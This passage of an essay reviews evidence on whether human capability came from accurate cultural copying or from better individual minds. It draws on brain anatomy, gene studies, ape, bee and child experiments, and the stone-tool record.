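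Both sides may be right, because humans could have a larger prefrontal share than any other primate and still have no more than is likely for a primate with so much cortex. In Donahue's figures, chimpanzees have almost four times as much cortex as macaques, and their prefrontal share is 17 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in macaques. Humans have almost four times as much cortex as chimpanzees. If the trend continued, about 23 per cent of the human cortex would be prefrontal, and the measured share is 21 per cent. However, two species are a weak basis for a trend, and Donahue and colleagues say that three are too few to test whether humans are exceptional.

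A constant prefrontal share of neurons is also poor evidence that nothing important changed. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* reports a share of 7.6 per cent in humans and 8 per cent in comparable areas in mice. Because the share is nearly the same in people and mice, it is unlikely to explain the difference between people and chimpanzees.

Parts of the brain outside the prefrontal cortex also grew. Based on the volumes that Amano and colleagues report, the human brainstem is about 2.4 times as large as a chimpanzee's, while the upper frontal lobe and the middle of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, are nearly six times as large. The enlarged areas include several that people use to work out what others think and want. This fits Tomasello's view that understanding other people made human culture possible, but selection could equally have enlarged these areas after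 people came to depend on culture.

Even these results vary with the baseline. Amano and colleagues found that the hippocampus and amygdala, which are important for memory and emotion, take up a smaller share of the brain in humans than in macaques. *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures* reports that the human hippocampus is 50 per cent larger than expected from ape brains. Amano and colleagues think the results probably conflict because they compared each region with the whole brain, while the earlier study left the cerebellum out of the comparison.

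Nobody has established that humans have a cortical area with no counterpart in other primates. Amano and colleagues matched all 39 of their regions across the three species, but this is not independent evidence because they had combined smaller areas to make the regions match. Brodmann found no counterparts in other primates for three human prefrontal areas, but later anatomists proposed some. Smaers and colleagues describe the basic prefrontal map as largely the same in humans and the monkeys of Africa and Asia.

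### Wiring

Evidence of change is stronger for the connections. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, scanned 46 individuals from 11 primate species. Relative to the rest of the brain, humans had much more prefrontal white matter than other primates, but there was no significant difference in grey matter. Donahue's figures support this finding. If the trend from macaques to chimpanzees had continued, about 9 per cent of human white matter would lie in front of the corpus callosum, but the measured share is 12 per cent. Gabi and colleagues disagree, because they found no more white matter in that region than the number of cells in the white matter would predict.

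Growth alone would change some of the brain's wiring. If every neuron in a growing cortex kept its long-range connections, the fibres would soon take up most of the space. Herculano-Houzel found that in larger primate brains a smaller fraction of cortical neurons send fibres through the white matter. By her formula, tripling the number of neurons would reduce that fraction by about 16 per cent. A scaled-up brain therefore has a larger share of local connections than a smaller one.

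Semendeferi's group later compared human and ape brains at a finer scale, noting that anatomists had so far found few structural differences between them. In *Spatial organization of neurons in the frontal pole sets humans apart*, Semendeferi, Teffer and colleagues (2011) measured the spacing of neurons in four areas of the cortex. Humans differed significantly from apes only at the frontal pole, the front of the brain, where human neurons have more room between them for connections.

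The best-known difference in wiring is in the arcuate fasciculus, a curved bundle of fibres that links the frontal and temporal lobes and is important for language. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues traced it with diffusion scans, which infer the direction of fibres from the movement of water along them. In humans the bundle reached far into the middle and lower temporal lobe, where people process the meanings of words, but this branch was much smaller or absent in chimpanzees and macaques. In 2025 Yannick Becker and colleagues reported that the chimpanzee bundle also reaches the middle temporal lobe, though much more weakly, so selection seems to have strengthened an existing connection rather than created a new one.

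Culture may account for some of the strengthening. In 2014 Michel Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues found that part of the arcuate fasciculus differed between literate and illiterate people, even when the literate people had learned to read as adults. Comparing adult humans with adult chimpanzees therefore partly measures what the humans have learned. Reading doesn't explain the whole difference, since people who can't read still speak and have a far more developed arcuate fasciculus than chimpanzees do.

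### Cells and genes

In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared gene activity in individual cells from the middle temporal lobe of humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, macaques and marmosets. Humans and the other great apes had nearly all the same types of cells, in similar proportions. A few hundred genes had patterns of activity found only in humans, and many of these genes affect the connections between neurons. Chimpanzee neurons resembled gorilla neurons more closely than human ones, even though chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas, so neurons must have changed faster on the human line. In 2025 Alexander Starr and Hunter Fraser found that one of the most common kinds of neuron in the outer layers of the cortex had changed especially fast. These neurons mostly connect one part of the cortex to another.

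Some of the genetic causes are known. Before a brain makes neurons, it makes progenitor cells, which divide to produce either more progenitors or neurons. A longer period of making progenitors leads to a larger brain. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. One stage of progenitor division lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee tissue. In this way, small changes in gene regulation could produce a much larger brain from the same developmental plan.

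Some genes found only in humans act on these progenitors. The *NOTCH2NL* genes are partial copies of an older gene, and they delay when progenitors turn into neurons. When researchers removed them from human organoids in 2018, the tissue matured early and stayed smaller. *ARHGAP11B* arose when another gene was partly duplicated about 5 million years ago, and it increases the number of progenitors. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put it into marmoset fetuses. A marmoset's cortex is normally almost smooth, but the cortex of these fetuses grew larger and began to fold.

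These genes mainly support the view that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, because they produce more of the usual cells. *SRGAP2C*, another gene that arose by duplication on the human line, also affects how neurons connect. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues gave it to mice, whose neurons then received more connections from other parts of the cortex. The mice also learned to distinguish textures better than ordinary mice. A mouse is a poor model of an early hominin, but this is direct evidence that one genetic change can improve learning without adding a new part to the brain.

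Most of the relevant changes are probably in the DNA that controls genes rather than in the genes themselves. Geneticists have found about 3,000 short stretches of DNA, called human accelerated regions, that hardly changed during most of mammal evolution and then changed quickly on the human line. Many act as switches for genes in the developing brain. In 2015 Lomax Boyd and colleagues gave mice either the human or the chimpanzee version of one of these switches, and the human version produced brains about 12 per cent larger. Few of the others have been tested this way, so nobody knows how many matter for the brain. The number of regions is more consistent with many small adjustments than with one decisive mutation. That fits Yudkowsky's long series of improvements, but it doesn't show that the series came before culture.

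### Slow growth and fossil skulls

Human brains also take unusually long to mature. Smaers and colleagues cite evidence that genes involved in building synapses, the junctions between neurons, are most active in the prefrontal cortex at about age five in humans but within a few months of birth in chimpanzees and macaques. Fibres in the cortex gain myelin, an insulating layer that speeds up signals, until sexual maturity in chimpanzees but until well into their twenties in humans.

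Slow brain development gives experience more time to shape the connections between neurons. This could make a person much better at acquiring culture even if the adult brain had the same parts in the same places, so measurements of adult anatomy may miss one of the most useful changes. This slow development may have begun early in human evolution. In 2020 Philipp Gunz and colleagues examined skulls of *Australopithecus afarensis*, Lucy's species, from more than 3 million years ago and concluded that its brain had an ape-like organisation but grew over a longer period than a chimpanzee's.

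Such studies use endocasts, which are casts or digital models of the inside of a skull, where the brain's folds can leave faint marks. Experts often disagree about which fold made which mark. Bruner (2017), in *Language, Paleoneurology, and the Fronto-Parietal System*, writes that the folds of the frontal lobe have followed a similar pattern in all human species for at least two million years, and that fossils had so far provided no evidence of special changes there. In 2021 Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues reached a different conclusion from skulls found at Dmanisi in Georgia, about 1.8 million years old, and others from Africa and Southeast Asia. They found that the earliest members of the genus *Homo* still had ape-like frontal lobes, and that the modern arrangement appeared between 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago.

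If Ponce de León and colleagues are right, the frontal lobes were reorganised well after hominins began to make stone tools and after some had left Africa. This is a problem for any theory in which a new frontal lobe came first, and also for the strong form of the copying account, because it suggests that the brain's organisation changed as well as its size. Brains and culture developing together would best fit this order, though the folds show only the outline of the change, not its effects.

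Brain size continued to increase afterwards. If the primate rule also held for extinct species, Herculano-Houzel's estimates imply about 27 to 35 billion neurons in *Australopithecus* and its close relatives, 62 billion in *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion in Neanderthals and their immediate predecessors. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) found that the relation between brain and body size shifted when hominins split from other primates, and again with humans and Neanderthals. The increase in brain size accelerated over time, as one would expect if larger brains and whatever made them useful reinforced each other.

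The most recent change was in the brain's shape. The first *Homo sapiens* already had brains of modern size, but their skulls were long and low. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the modern rounded shape developed gradually and was complete only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Much of the rounding comes from bulging in the parietal lobes, at the top and back of the brain, and in the cerebellum. The rounding may reflect changes in how the brain developed, or partly the effect of a smaller face on the skull. This change ended long before farming began, so it can't explain anything people have achieved since then.

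### Which versions of the claim survive

The claim that the human brain has no new major parts is well supported. Its main divisions and nearly all its known cell types have counterparts in other apes, and the connection that seemed most likely to be new also exists in chimpanzees, in a weaker form. Researchers may still find a small new area or a rare cell type, but they have looked hard enough that a major new part is unlikely.

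The parts of the human brain did not all grow in proportion, so the claim that there was no reorganisation is false in that sense. The claim is more defensible if it means that human brains mostly continue trends seen in other primates. Neuron numbers and prefrontal grey matter roughly fit those trends, but prefrontal white matter, the arcuate fasciculus, the spacing of neurons at the frontal pole and the slow timetable of growth probably don't. These are differences of degree, but there are too many of them to dismiss.

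None of this evidence suggests that the changes were all functionally unimportant. A threefold increase in neurons could be important, and *SRGAP2C* improved learning in mice. Most of the evidence for similarity consists of volumes and cell counts, which give the most weight to the largest parts of the brain. But "even small parts can be potent", as Hanson told AI Impacts. For example, a stroke that destroys a few cubic centimetres of the left frontal lobe can leave a person barely able to speak. If accurate copying depended on the modest improvements Hanson has in mind, the necessary changes could be just as small.

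## What experiments on apes, other animals and people show

Behavioural tests are a more direct way to study copying than brain scans and cell counts, because researchers can give people and other animals the same task and see who learns it, and how. Scans and cell counts can't show whether changes in the human brain made people better at copying.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward after its container had moved. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better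 on both kinds of task. Tomasello, one of the researchers, expected them to do better only on the social ones.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Skill | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding other minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

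The biggest difference by far was in social learning, where each participant watched a person solve a problem that was simple but not obvious, then tried it. This skill accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the children's overall social score and the chimpanzees', though each individual had only three trials to test it. Participants could get many of the physical tasks right by guessing, which raises low scores and makes the species look more alike than they are.

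Chimpanzees and children tied on causality overall, but each did better on some tasks. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74 per cent against 23), while children were better at inferring where a reward was from a noise it made (85 per cent against 61). Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans may therefore specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would fit Osiurak and Reynaud's view that reasoning about physical causes is central to human technology.

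The most serious objection is that the children and the apes were raised differently. The children had spent their whole lives with people who talked to them, pointed things out and showed them how objects worked, and they had been speaking for about a year. The apes had grown up in sanctuaries. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with another ape than with a human partner, and that the children were shyer than the apes in the test setting. This is a good answer to the worry that the apes were uncomfortable, but it doesn't address what the children had already learned at home.

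In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues compared apes raised in zoos or laboratories with a small group that people had raised in a rich social setting with a lot of communication. The human-raised apes did better, especially at communication, and their scores were close to those of the children Herrmann tested. Some of the gap between apes and children therefore comes from how they were raised. Nobody has run the full comparison, with apes and children raised the same way.

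### Copying steps that do nothing

Herrmann's test measured whether participants learned from a demonstration, but not what they learned. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, separated imitation from emulation by adding useless steps to the demonstration. A person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The box was either opaque or transparent, and anyone watching the transparent one could see that the stick never reached the reward from above.

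Twelve young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary saw both boxes. Those that began with the opaque box typically aimed 59 per cent of their pokes at the useless top hole, but only 6 per cent when they moved on to the transparent box. Those that began with the transparent box ignored the top hole from the start, and mostly kept ignoring it with the opaque box. Sixteen children aged three and four, from nurseries in Scotland, aimed between 71 and 80 per cent of their pokes at the top hole whichever box they had, even though the experimenter had left the room and had told them to do whatever they thought necessary.

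Chimpanzees can imitate. They copied more of the demonstration when they couldn't see how a box worked, and they tended to open its door the way they had seen, by lifting or sliding it. The children kept copying even when they could have worked out a shorter method. Copying every step is wasteful with a transparent box, but it is the right policy for a procedure like preparing bitter manioc, where a learner can't tell which steps matter.

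The children were not copying blindly. They saw each demonstration three times before their first attempt, which may have suggested that every step was deliberate. In an earlier study by Stephen Want and Paul Harris, the demonstrator said "Oops" after a mistake, and three-year-olds left the mistake out. Horner and Whiten think the children may have paid more attention to the actions and seen them as intentional, while the chimpanzees focused on the result.

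These groups are too small to support fine distinctions, and differences in upbringing again complicate the comparison. Horner and Whiten cite a 1993 study by Tomasello's team in which human-raised chimpanzees imitated new actions much more than mother-raised ones did. Imitation also varies among human children. Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli reported in 2010 that San children in the Kalahari copied useless steps much as city children did, but in 2015 Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found very little such copying among the children of Aka foragers in central Africa. That variation fits Heyes's view that people partly learn how to imitate.

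### A puzzle box with three stages

Accumulation takes more than one act of copying. For *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) built a box in which each solution depended on the one before. Sliding a door gave access to a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and grapes for the animals and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

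Thirty-five children aged three and four worked on the box in eight groups for two and a half hours, and 15 reached the third stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees in four groups reached it in 30 hours, and four others reached the second. No capuchin monkey reached the third stage in 53 hours. The researchers then trained one female chimpanzee in each of four more groups to solve the whole box, but the other chimpanzees in those groups did little better.

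The children told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied what they had just seen, and gave away stickers 215 times. The researchers recorded 23 clear cases of teaching among the children and none among the animals, and no animal voluntarily gave away food. All 15 children who reached the third stage had been taught, had received a gift, or had mostly copied the actions they saw. Dean and colleagues concluded that accumulation needs teaching, imitation and generosity together. They found no evidence for several other explanations, such as dominant animals keeping the others away or theft making the effort pointless.

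They did not, however, give the box to children on their own. In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave 35 children up to 20 minutes each alone with the box, and some reached the last stage without help. The box therefore tests step-by-step improvement, but not the stronger kind of cumulative culture that the copying account requires, which produces things no one individual could invent.

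This control also suggests that the children were probably better than the chimpanzees at working out the box itself, as well as at learning from one another, since a child alone could do in 20 minutes what only one chimpanzee in 33 did in 30 hours. The children may also have been more familiar with buttons and dials. Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* reports that Victoria Horner was similarly cautious and thought the data did not show a complete absence of cumulative culture in chimpanzees.

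A different task did go beyond what young children could invent. In *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017) tested whether children aged four to six could copy a tower design that no child in a comparison group had produced alone. Some children saw both the building process and the finished tower, and others saw only the finished tower. Both groups built taller towers than children who had seen neither. Emulation can therefore be enough when an object's structure is visible, as Clarke and Heyes argued. It would help much less with making a poison, because the finished product doesn't show how long to boil it.

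Accumulation also requires learners to give up a method that works. The chimpanzees in *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* practised a laborious way of getting a token from a box until it became routine, then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a few switched, though most of those who watched a skilled companion did so later, after the researchers made the old method far less efficient. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test with 167 American children aged three to five. Most adopted the better method.

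Dean and colleagues had rejected this kind of conservatism as an explanation because their chimpanzees kept handling the buttons and dials after solving the first stage. The results are compatible if chimpanzees explore the unfamiliar parts of a box but are slow to abandon a routine that still works. Such a population could copy quite accurately and still improve very little.

### Learning what one could not discover

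Ape traditions might last through local enhancement alone. Each generation would spend time near nuts and stones and reinvent nut-cracking. Some researchers use the term "zone of latent solutions" for the behaviours that members of a species could invent without copying. They argue that only people learn methods outside their zone. Captive apes that saw no demonstrations have indeed invented some of the techniques that wild apes use.

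Two studies published in March 2024 tested this claim. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) studied 66 chimpanzees living in two large groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, drop the ball in and push the drawer back. For three months each group had a working machine and about 75 balls, but no chimpanzee solved it. Both groups wanted the peanuts enough that they once broke the lid off. The researchers then trained one female from each group and let the others watch her. Over the next two months, 14 of the other 64 learned the skill.

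Each of the 14 chimpanzees that learned had seen at least nine successes before its own first, and the order in which they learned matched how often they had watched. But a chimpanzee called Renate saw 406 successes and never got a reward. If about one companion in five learns, an expert needs at least five companions to produce one successor. A large sanctuary group can supply that many, but an animal that forages with a few relatives would have more trouble finding them.

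The comparison with the first three months is imperfect because thieves stole much of the video from that period and the setup later changed. In the second phase, the machine stood at the fence of the chimpanzees' building and an experimenter handed out the rewards. Every group that had the new setup also had a trained chimpanzee. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also leave open whether the learners copied the whole sequence or learned only that the ball had something to do with the drawer and worked out the rest.

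Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found a similar result in an animal with a tiny brain. To open a box, a bee had to push a blue tab aside, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to uncover sugar solution. Bees in three colonies without a demonstrator had access to the boxes for 36 or 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and none opened one. Even the demonstrators learned only because the researchers put extra sugar under the blue tab at first. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned both steps by foraging beside a demonstrator, without getting a reward for the first step.

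The details suggest that the learners could have acquired the skill through ordinary association, without anything like imitation. Some demonstrators squeezed between the two tabs in a single movement, and others pushed one tab and then went round to the other. All five learners had a squeezing partner. They often followed so closely that they made the same movement, and soon afterwards they tasted sugar. The skill was also shaky, since only two of the five are known to have opened ten or more boxes alone, and the researchers did not test whether it would last in a colony.

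Many researchers had thought that human culture was distinctive because people can learn from others what they could not discover alone. If bumblebees can do this too, the ability can't explain why humans built cities. But neither experiment required the animals to improve anything. The researchers supplied the step that is normally missing by inventing the solution and training the first expert, so a species whose members can learn a difficult practice may still never produce one.

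"Could not discover alone" is also a loose standard, because it depends on how many animals try and for how long. Bridges and colleagues accept that one bee in a million might solve their box alone. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes a study in which five chimpanzees tested alone invented only part of a sequence, but some members of a group without a trained demonstrator eventually found the whole sequence.

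Chimpanzees don't learn every useful skill they see. The 2023 study *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* tested four chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary under six conditions, including full demonstrations, and none learned the skill. Four animals are too few to generalize to the species, and the demonstrators were people, not chimpanzees. But the result matters for human origins because flaking stone is one of the first skills that hominins are known to have passed on.

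### Whether wild chimpanzees accumulate culture

Some wild chimpanzees use several tools in sequence, for example to open a termite nest and then fish inside it. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued from decades of fieldwork that such techniques look like local additions to a simpler, widely shared repertoire. But he inferred this history from present differences between sites, as *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out, and nobody watched the additions happen.

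Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024), in *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, looked for traces of that history in genes. Female chimpanzees usually leave the group they were born in and can take skills with them. The researchers used genetic markers of past migration to work out which populations had exchanged members, then compared the result with each population's behaviours. According to the University of Zurich, where some of the team work, migrating females had connected sites with a complex set of tools to sites with simpler versions of it. One would expect this if chimpanzees had built the complex sets by adding to the simple ones.

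The genetic evidence strengthens Boesch's argument but is still indirect. Populations that exchange females also tend to live near each other and eat similar food, so they might invent similar tools independently. If this interpretation is right, chimpanzees have accumulated culture in only a few cases. Gunasekaram and colleagues suggest that limited movement between groups held chimpanzees back, and that more movement in the genus *Homo* made people dependent on exchange. The decisive change would then be social, with more people to learn from, and would not require a jump in the ability to copy.

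Accumulation may not need much skill in the learner. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, baboons at touch screens tried to reproduce patterns of coloured squares from memory, and each baboon's attempt, mistakes included, became the pattern the next one had to copy. Over the chain the patterns became more regular, and the baboons reproduced them more accurately because earlier mistakes had turned hard patterns into easier ones. The patterns did not become more useful, however, and once a pattern is easy to remember there is little left to improve.

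In 2024 the anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman argued that human culture is special because it is open-ended, meaning that the range of possible variants never runs out. Homing pigeons that improve their flight routes can do no better than the best route home, whereas people who improve a bow can go on to invent a fiddle. Morgan and Feldman don't think human culture is unique in accumulating or in its accuracy. A young leafcutter ant queen leaves home with a mouthful of her mother's fungus and starts her own garden from it, so ants also pass on a crop that has changed over millions of years. They tentatively attribute the open-endedness of human culture to an ability to plan and remember long sequences of actions made up of smaller goals.

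This dispute is partly about words, because researchers who use the stronger definition already treat cumulative culture as open-ended. But the proposal also changes what the copying account has to explain. If other species can copy accurately and even accumulate a little, reliable copying can't be the whole cause of human capability, and the ability to combine many steps seems more like a feature of a better individual mind. The proposal is hard to test, because experimental tasks always have a best answer and a culture that has stopped improving looks much like one that improves very slowly.

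### Whether improvement needs understanding

Experiments with adults can test the better-minds prediction that technology stops improving when nobody understands it even roughly. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Weights near the hub make the wheel easier to turn, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start. Each person in a chain of five had five attempts, and the next person saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

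The wheels became much faster along the chains, but people late in a chain were no better than people early in it at predicting which of two wheels would win. In other chains, participants also wrote down a theory for the next person, which did not speed up improvement. Most theories covered only one of the two principles, and people who inherited such a theory explored fewer arrangements and tended to miss the other principle. These results are the best experimental support for the idea that the Inuit could improve a bow without anyone working out why it got better.

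Supporters of technical reasoning disagreed. In 2021 Osiurak and colleagues partly replicated the study and found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved. They also distinguish being able to state a principle from having a practical grasp of what to try next. Someone who moves a weight towards the hub already knows that weights affect motion, and improving the wheel may require no more reasoning than that. It is still unclear whether greater understanding led to the better wheels, because people who inherited good wheels also saw better examples and may have learned from them.

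The task was also easy for people who understood little, because every arrangement produced a wheel that rolled and a timer gave an exact score. By contrast, most random changes to a kayak would make it leak, and a hunter has to judge a bow from a few shots in changing wind. Real craftsmen seem to fall between the two positions. In 2021 Jacob Harris and colleagues questioned Hadza men in Tanzania about the design of their bows and found that they understood some of the mechanics but not all. There is therefore good evidence that people can improve tools without fully understanding them, but not that they can do so without any understanding, because no experiment has used people who lack a practical feel for objects.

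Practices that are useful only when understood are harder to preserve. Bill Thompson and colleagues (2022) had 3,450 people sort a row of pictures into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. A good sorting method, or algorithm, needs few comparisons, but few people discovered the best ones. Each person learned from members of the previous generation and then taught the next, for 12 generations in 20 separate populations. The best algorithms survived when people could choose whom to learn from, but when teachers were assigned at random, these algorithms often died out and simpler ones that were easier to pass on replaced them.

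A population can keep a rare discovery even when most learners fail to grasp it, provided that learners can find the few people who have it. Cox and Adams had to build the judgement of quality into their simulation, but in this experiment real people chose whom to copy. They could use scores, whereas a young hunter has only people's reputations as a rough guide. Some participants had to reason well to produce the algorithms, and copying then preserved them, so the experiment shows good reasoning and copying depending on each other.

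### From living learners to the first ones

Kulveit's warning that living people's abilities may be products of culture, not its original cause, applies to these experiments too. Dean and colleagues say they assumed that teaching, imitation and generosity work today much as they did in ancestral environments, but their participants had already been taught by adults for three or four years. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* raises the same problem for teaching. Preventing people from teaching in a laboratory can show how much they rely on it now, but not whether the first toolmakers relied on it.

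Apes are an imperfect substitute for those toolmakers. Chimpanzees have kept evolving since their line split from ours, so a modern chimpanzee may copy better or worse than the last common ancestor did. When chimpanzees and people share an ability, such as learning a sequence from a skilled companion, the simplest explanation is that the ancestor had it too, so early hominins likely started with some capacity to copy. When the two species differ, as in copying useless steps, the comparison doesn't show when the change happened.

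Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills had probably not evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, because its brain seems to have grown in childhood more like a chimpanzee's and its groups left few signs of elaborate cultural differences. If they are right, hominins made stone tools for more than a million years before they could learn from one another as modern two-year-olds do.

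## What the archaeological record shows about timing and speed

Archaeologists have to date when hominins first copied well enough for practices to build up from what those hominins left behind, because studying living learners can't show when it happened. Most of what survives is stone, since wood, hide and plant fibre usually rot, and a method of preparing manioc would leave almost no trace. Hominins flaked stone throughout the past 3.3 million years, so archaeologists can compare changes in the tools with changes in the skulls and ask whether capability rose when copying improved, when brains grew, or later than both.

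### From flakes to composite tools

The first widespread tools, called Oldowan, are sharp flakes that hominins struck from a stone held in the hand. According to Key, the oldest known Oldowan site, Nyayanga in Kenya, is about 2.9 million years old. Around 1.76 million years ago some toolmakers, probably *Homo erectus*, began flaking large stones on both faces to make handaxes, long tools with a sharp edge. Hominins kept making handaxes for well over a million years.

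Handaxes did change, but very little over 50,000 generations. Early makers mostly trimmed the edges, and from about a million years ago, some also thinned the whole tool. By about 500,000 years ago, some were preparing the edge of the stone before an important blow so that the flake would come off cleanly. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) breaks toolmaking into goals within goals, and counts six levels for striking a flake this way and four for an Oldowan flake.

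Accurate copying might explain the stability, because copying alone only preserves a method. Alternatively, each generation may have reinvented much of the tool, since stone breaks in a few predictable ways and everyone wanted a long cutting edge. In 2016 Raymond Corbey and colleagues suggested that genes partly guided handaxe making, as they do birdsong. Whichever explanation is right, the stability is a problem for the copying account. If *Homo erectus* copied accurately, accurate copying was not enough to make practices accumulate quickly, and if it did not, brains had roughly doubled in size before accurate copying began.

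Composite tools came much later. A stone-tipped spear needs a shaft, a point, and a binding or glue, and each part has to be prepared before assembly. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* treats such tools and the late handaxes as the earliest evidence of cumulative culture, partly because using glue is very hard to learn by watching. Wooden spears, digging sticks and built structures appear by at least 400,000 years ago, according to Key. Between 320,000 and 280,000 years ago, toolmakers in Kenya and South Africa were shaping stones so that a single blow would detach a flake of a planned form.

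### Counting the steps

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, turned this impression of growing complexity into a measurement. Their method had three stages:

1. They broke toolmaking into distinct steps. The list in Paige and Perreault (2023), *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, has 33 of them, such as rotating the stone, grinding an edge, or heating the stone to make it easier to flake.
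2. They read published descriptions of ancient toolmaking and recorded which steps each sequence included. A step counts once however often the toolmaker repeated it, so the total measures the variety of techniques and not the number of blows.
3. They compared the totals with a baseline, meaning the number of steps that toolmakers can reach without cumulative culture.

The baseline comes from three comparisons in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige, 2022), the dissertation behind the project. Chimpanzees crack nuts in two steps, using a hammer and an anvil. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle in the Republic of Congo use up to six steps to make and maintain a brush-tipped stick for catching termites. In an experiment by Mark Moore and Yinika Perston, a skilled person struck flakes from randomly chosen places on a stone, with no tool in mind. Some of the resulting objects looked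 like handaxes and others like carefully prepared stones, and the longest sequence had five steps.

ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that sequences had one to six steps between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago, which is within the baseline. They had four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. Paige and Perreault concluded that cumulative culture began near the start of the Middle Pleistocene, the period from about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago.

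Paige's dissertation had used the same method and much of the same evidence, but put the start of accumulation much earlier, at about 1.8 million years ago. Toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda were then using seven steps, one more than the termite-fishing chimpanzees. The date depends on whether one step above the baseline is enough or whether complexity must also rise quickly. The later date is the better estimate of when accumulation became fast, but accumulation could have started slowly long before.

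Only 12 of the 56 sequences in the dissertation are more than about 800,000 years old, and the larger, later sample is more likely to include an unusually long sequence. But the median also rose, from five steps in the early group to ten between about 770,000 and 12,000 years ago, and a larger sample alone would not produce that increase. The data include no sites from Asia, South America or West Africa.

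The baseline may be too high. Paige combined every step observers had reported in the chimpanzee group into one sequence, and notes that the termite brush may itself be a product of accumulated culture. If so, a six-step hominin tool could be too. Tools below the baseline may also have depended on copying, since people may still copy a skill they could have invented alone. More steps don't always mean more capability, since a better method may well have fewer. *Complexity and technological evolution* (2017) also questions the evidence that technology steadily becomes more complex.

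Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human*, reached a similar date with a different method. For each of 103 practices that appeared in the Palaeolithic, from flaking stone to painting, they estimated the least demanding form of teaching that would keep it going. They concluded that people were explaining things to learners, perhaps with gestures and some speech, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. The estimates are their own judgements, revised after consulting other specialists, so the agreement is encouraging but isn't a second measurement.

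### Whether the first toolmakers copied

Some archaeologists think detailed copying began with the first flaked tools. Stout and colleagues (2019), in *Archaeology and the origins of human cumulative culture*, studied three sites at Gona in Ethiopia, all about 2.6 million years old, where toolmakers had flaked stone in somewhat different ways. If each maker had learned alone, the differences should reflect the local stone. The researchers tested this by making replica tools, and found that neither the size, shape and quality of the stone nor how heavily it had been worked explained the differences. They inferred that the toolmakers in each group had copied their method from one another.

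This is good evidence against one alternative, but local enhancement could also produce local habits if young hominins started with the stones their mothers had left and worked out the rest themselves.

In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) tested whether people need to copy others to learn early stone-flaking techniques. They recruited people who knew nothing about flaking stone and gave them no demonstration. Popular Archaeology reports that all 25 worked out the techniques on their own. This shows that the tools themselves are not proof of copying. It doesn't show that an australopithecine could have done the same, because a modern adult has about three times the brain volume of an early toolmaker and has used knives since childhood.

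Another argument for early copying is that learning to flake stone was slow and dangerous, so natural selection would have favoured hominins that learned from others. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) objects that such arguments tend to assume that early toolmakers already had some ability to copy techniques.

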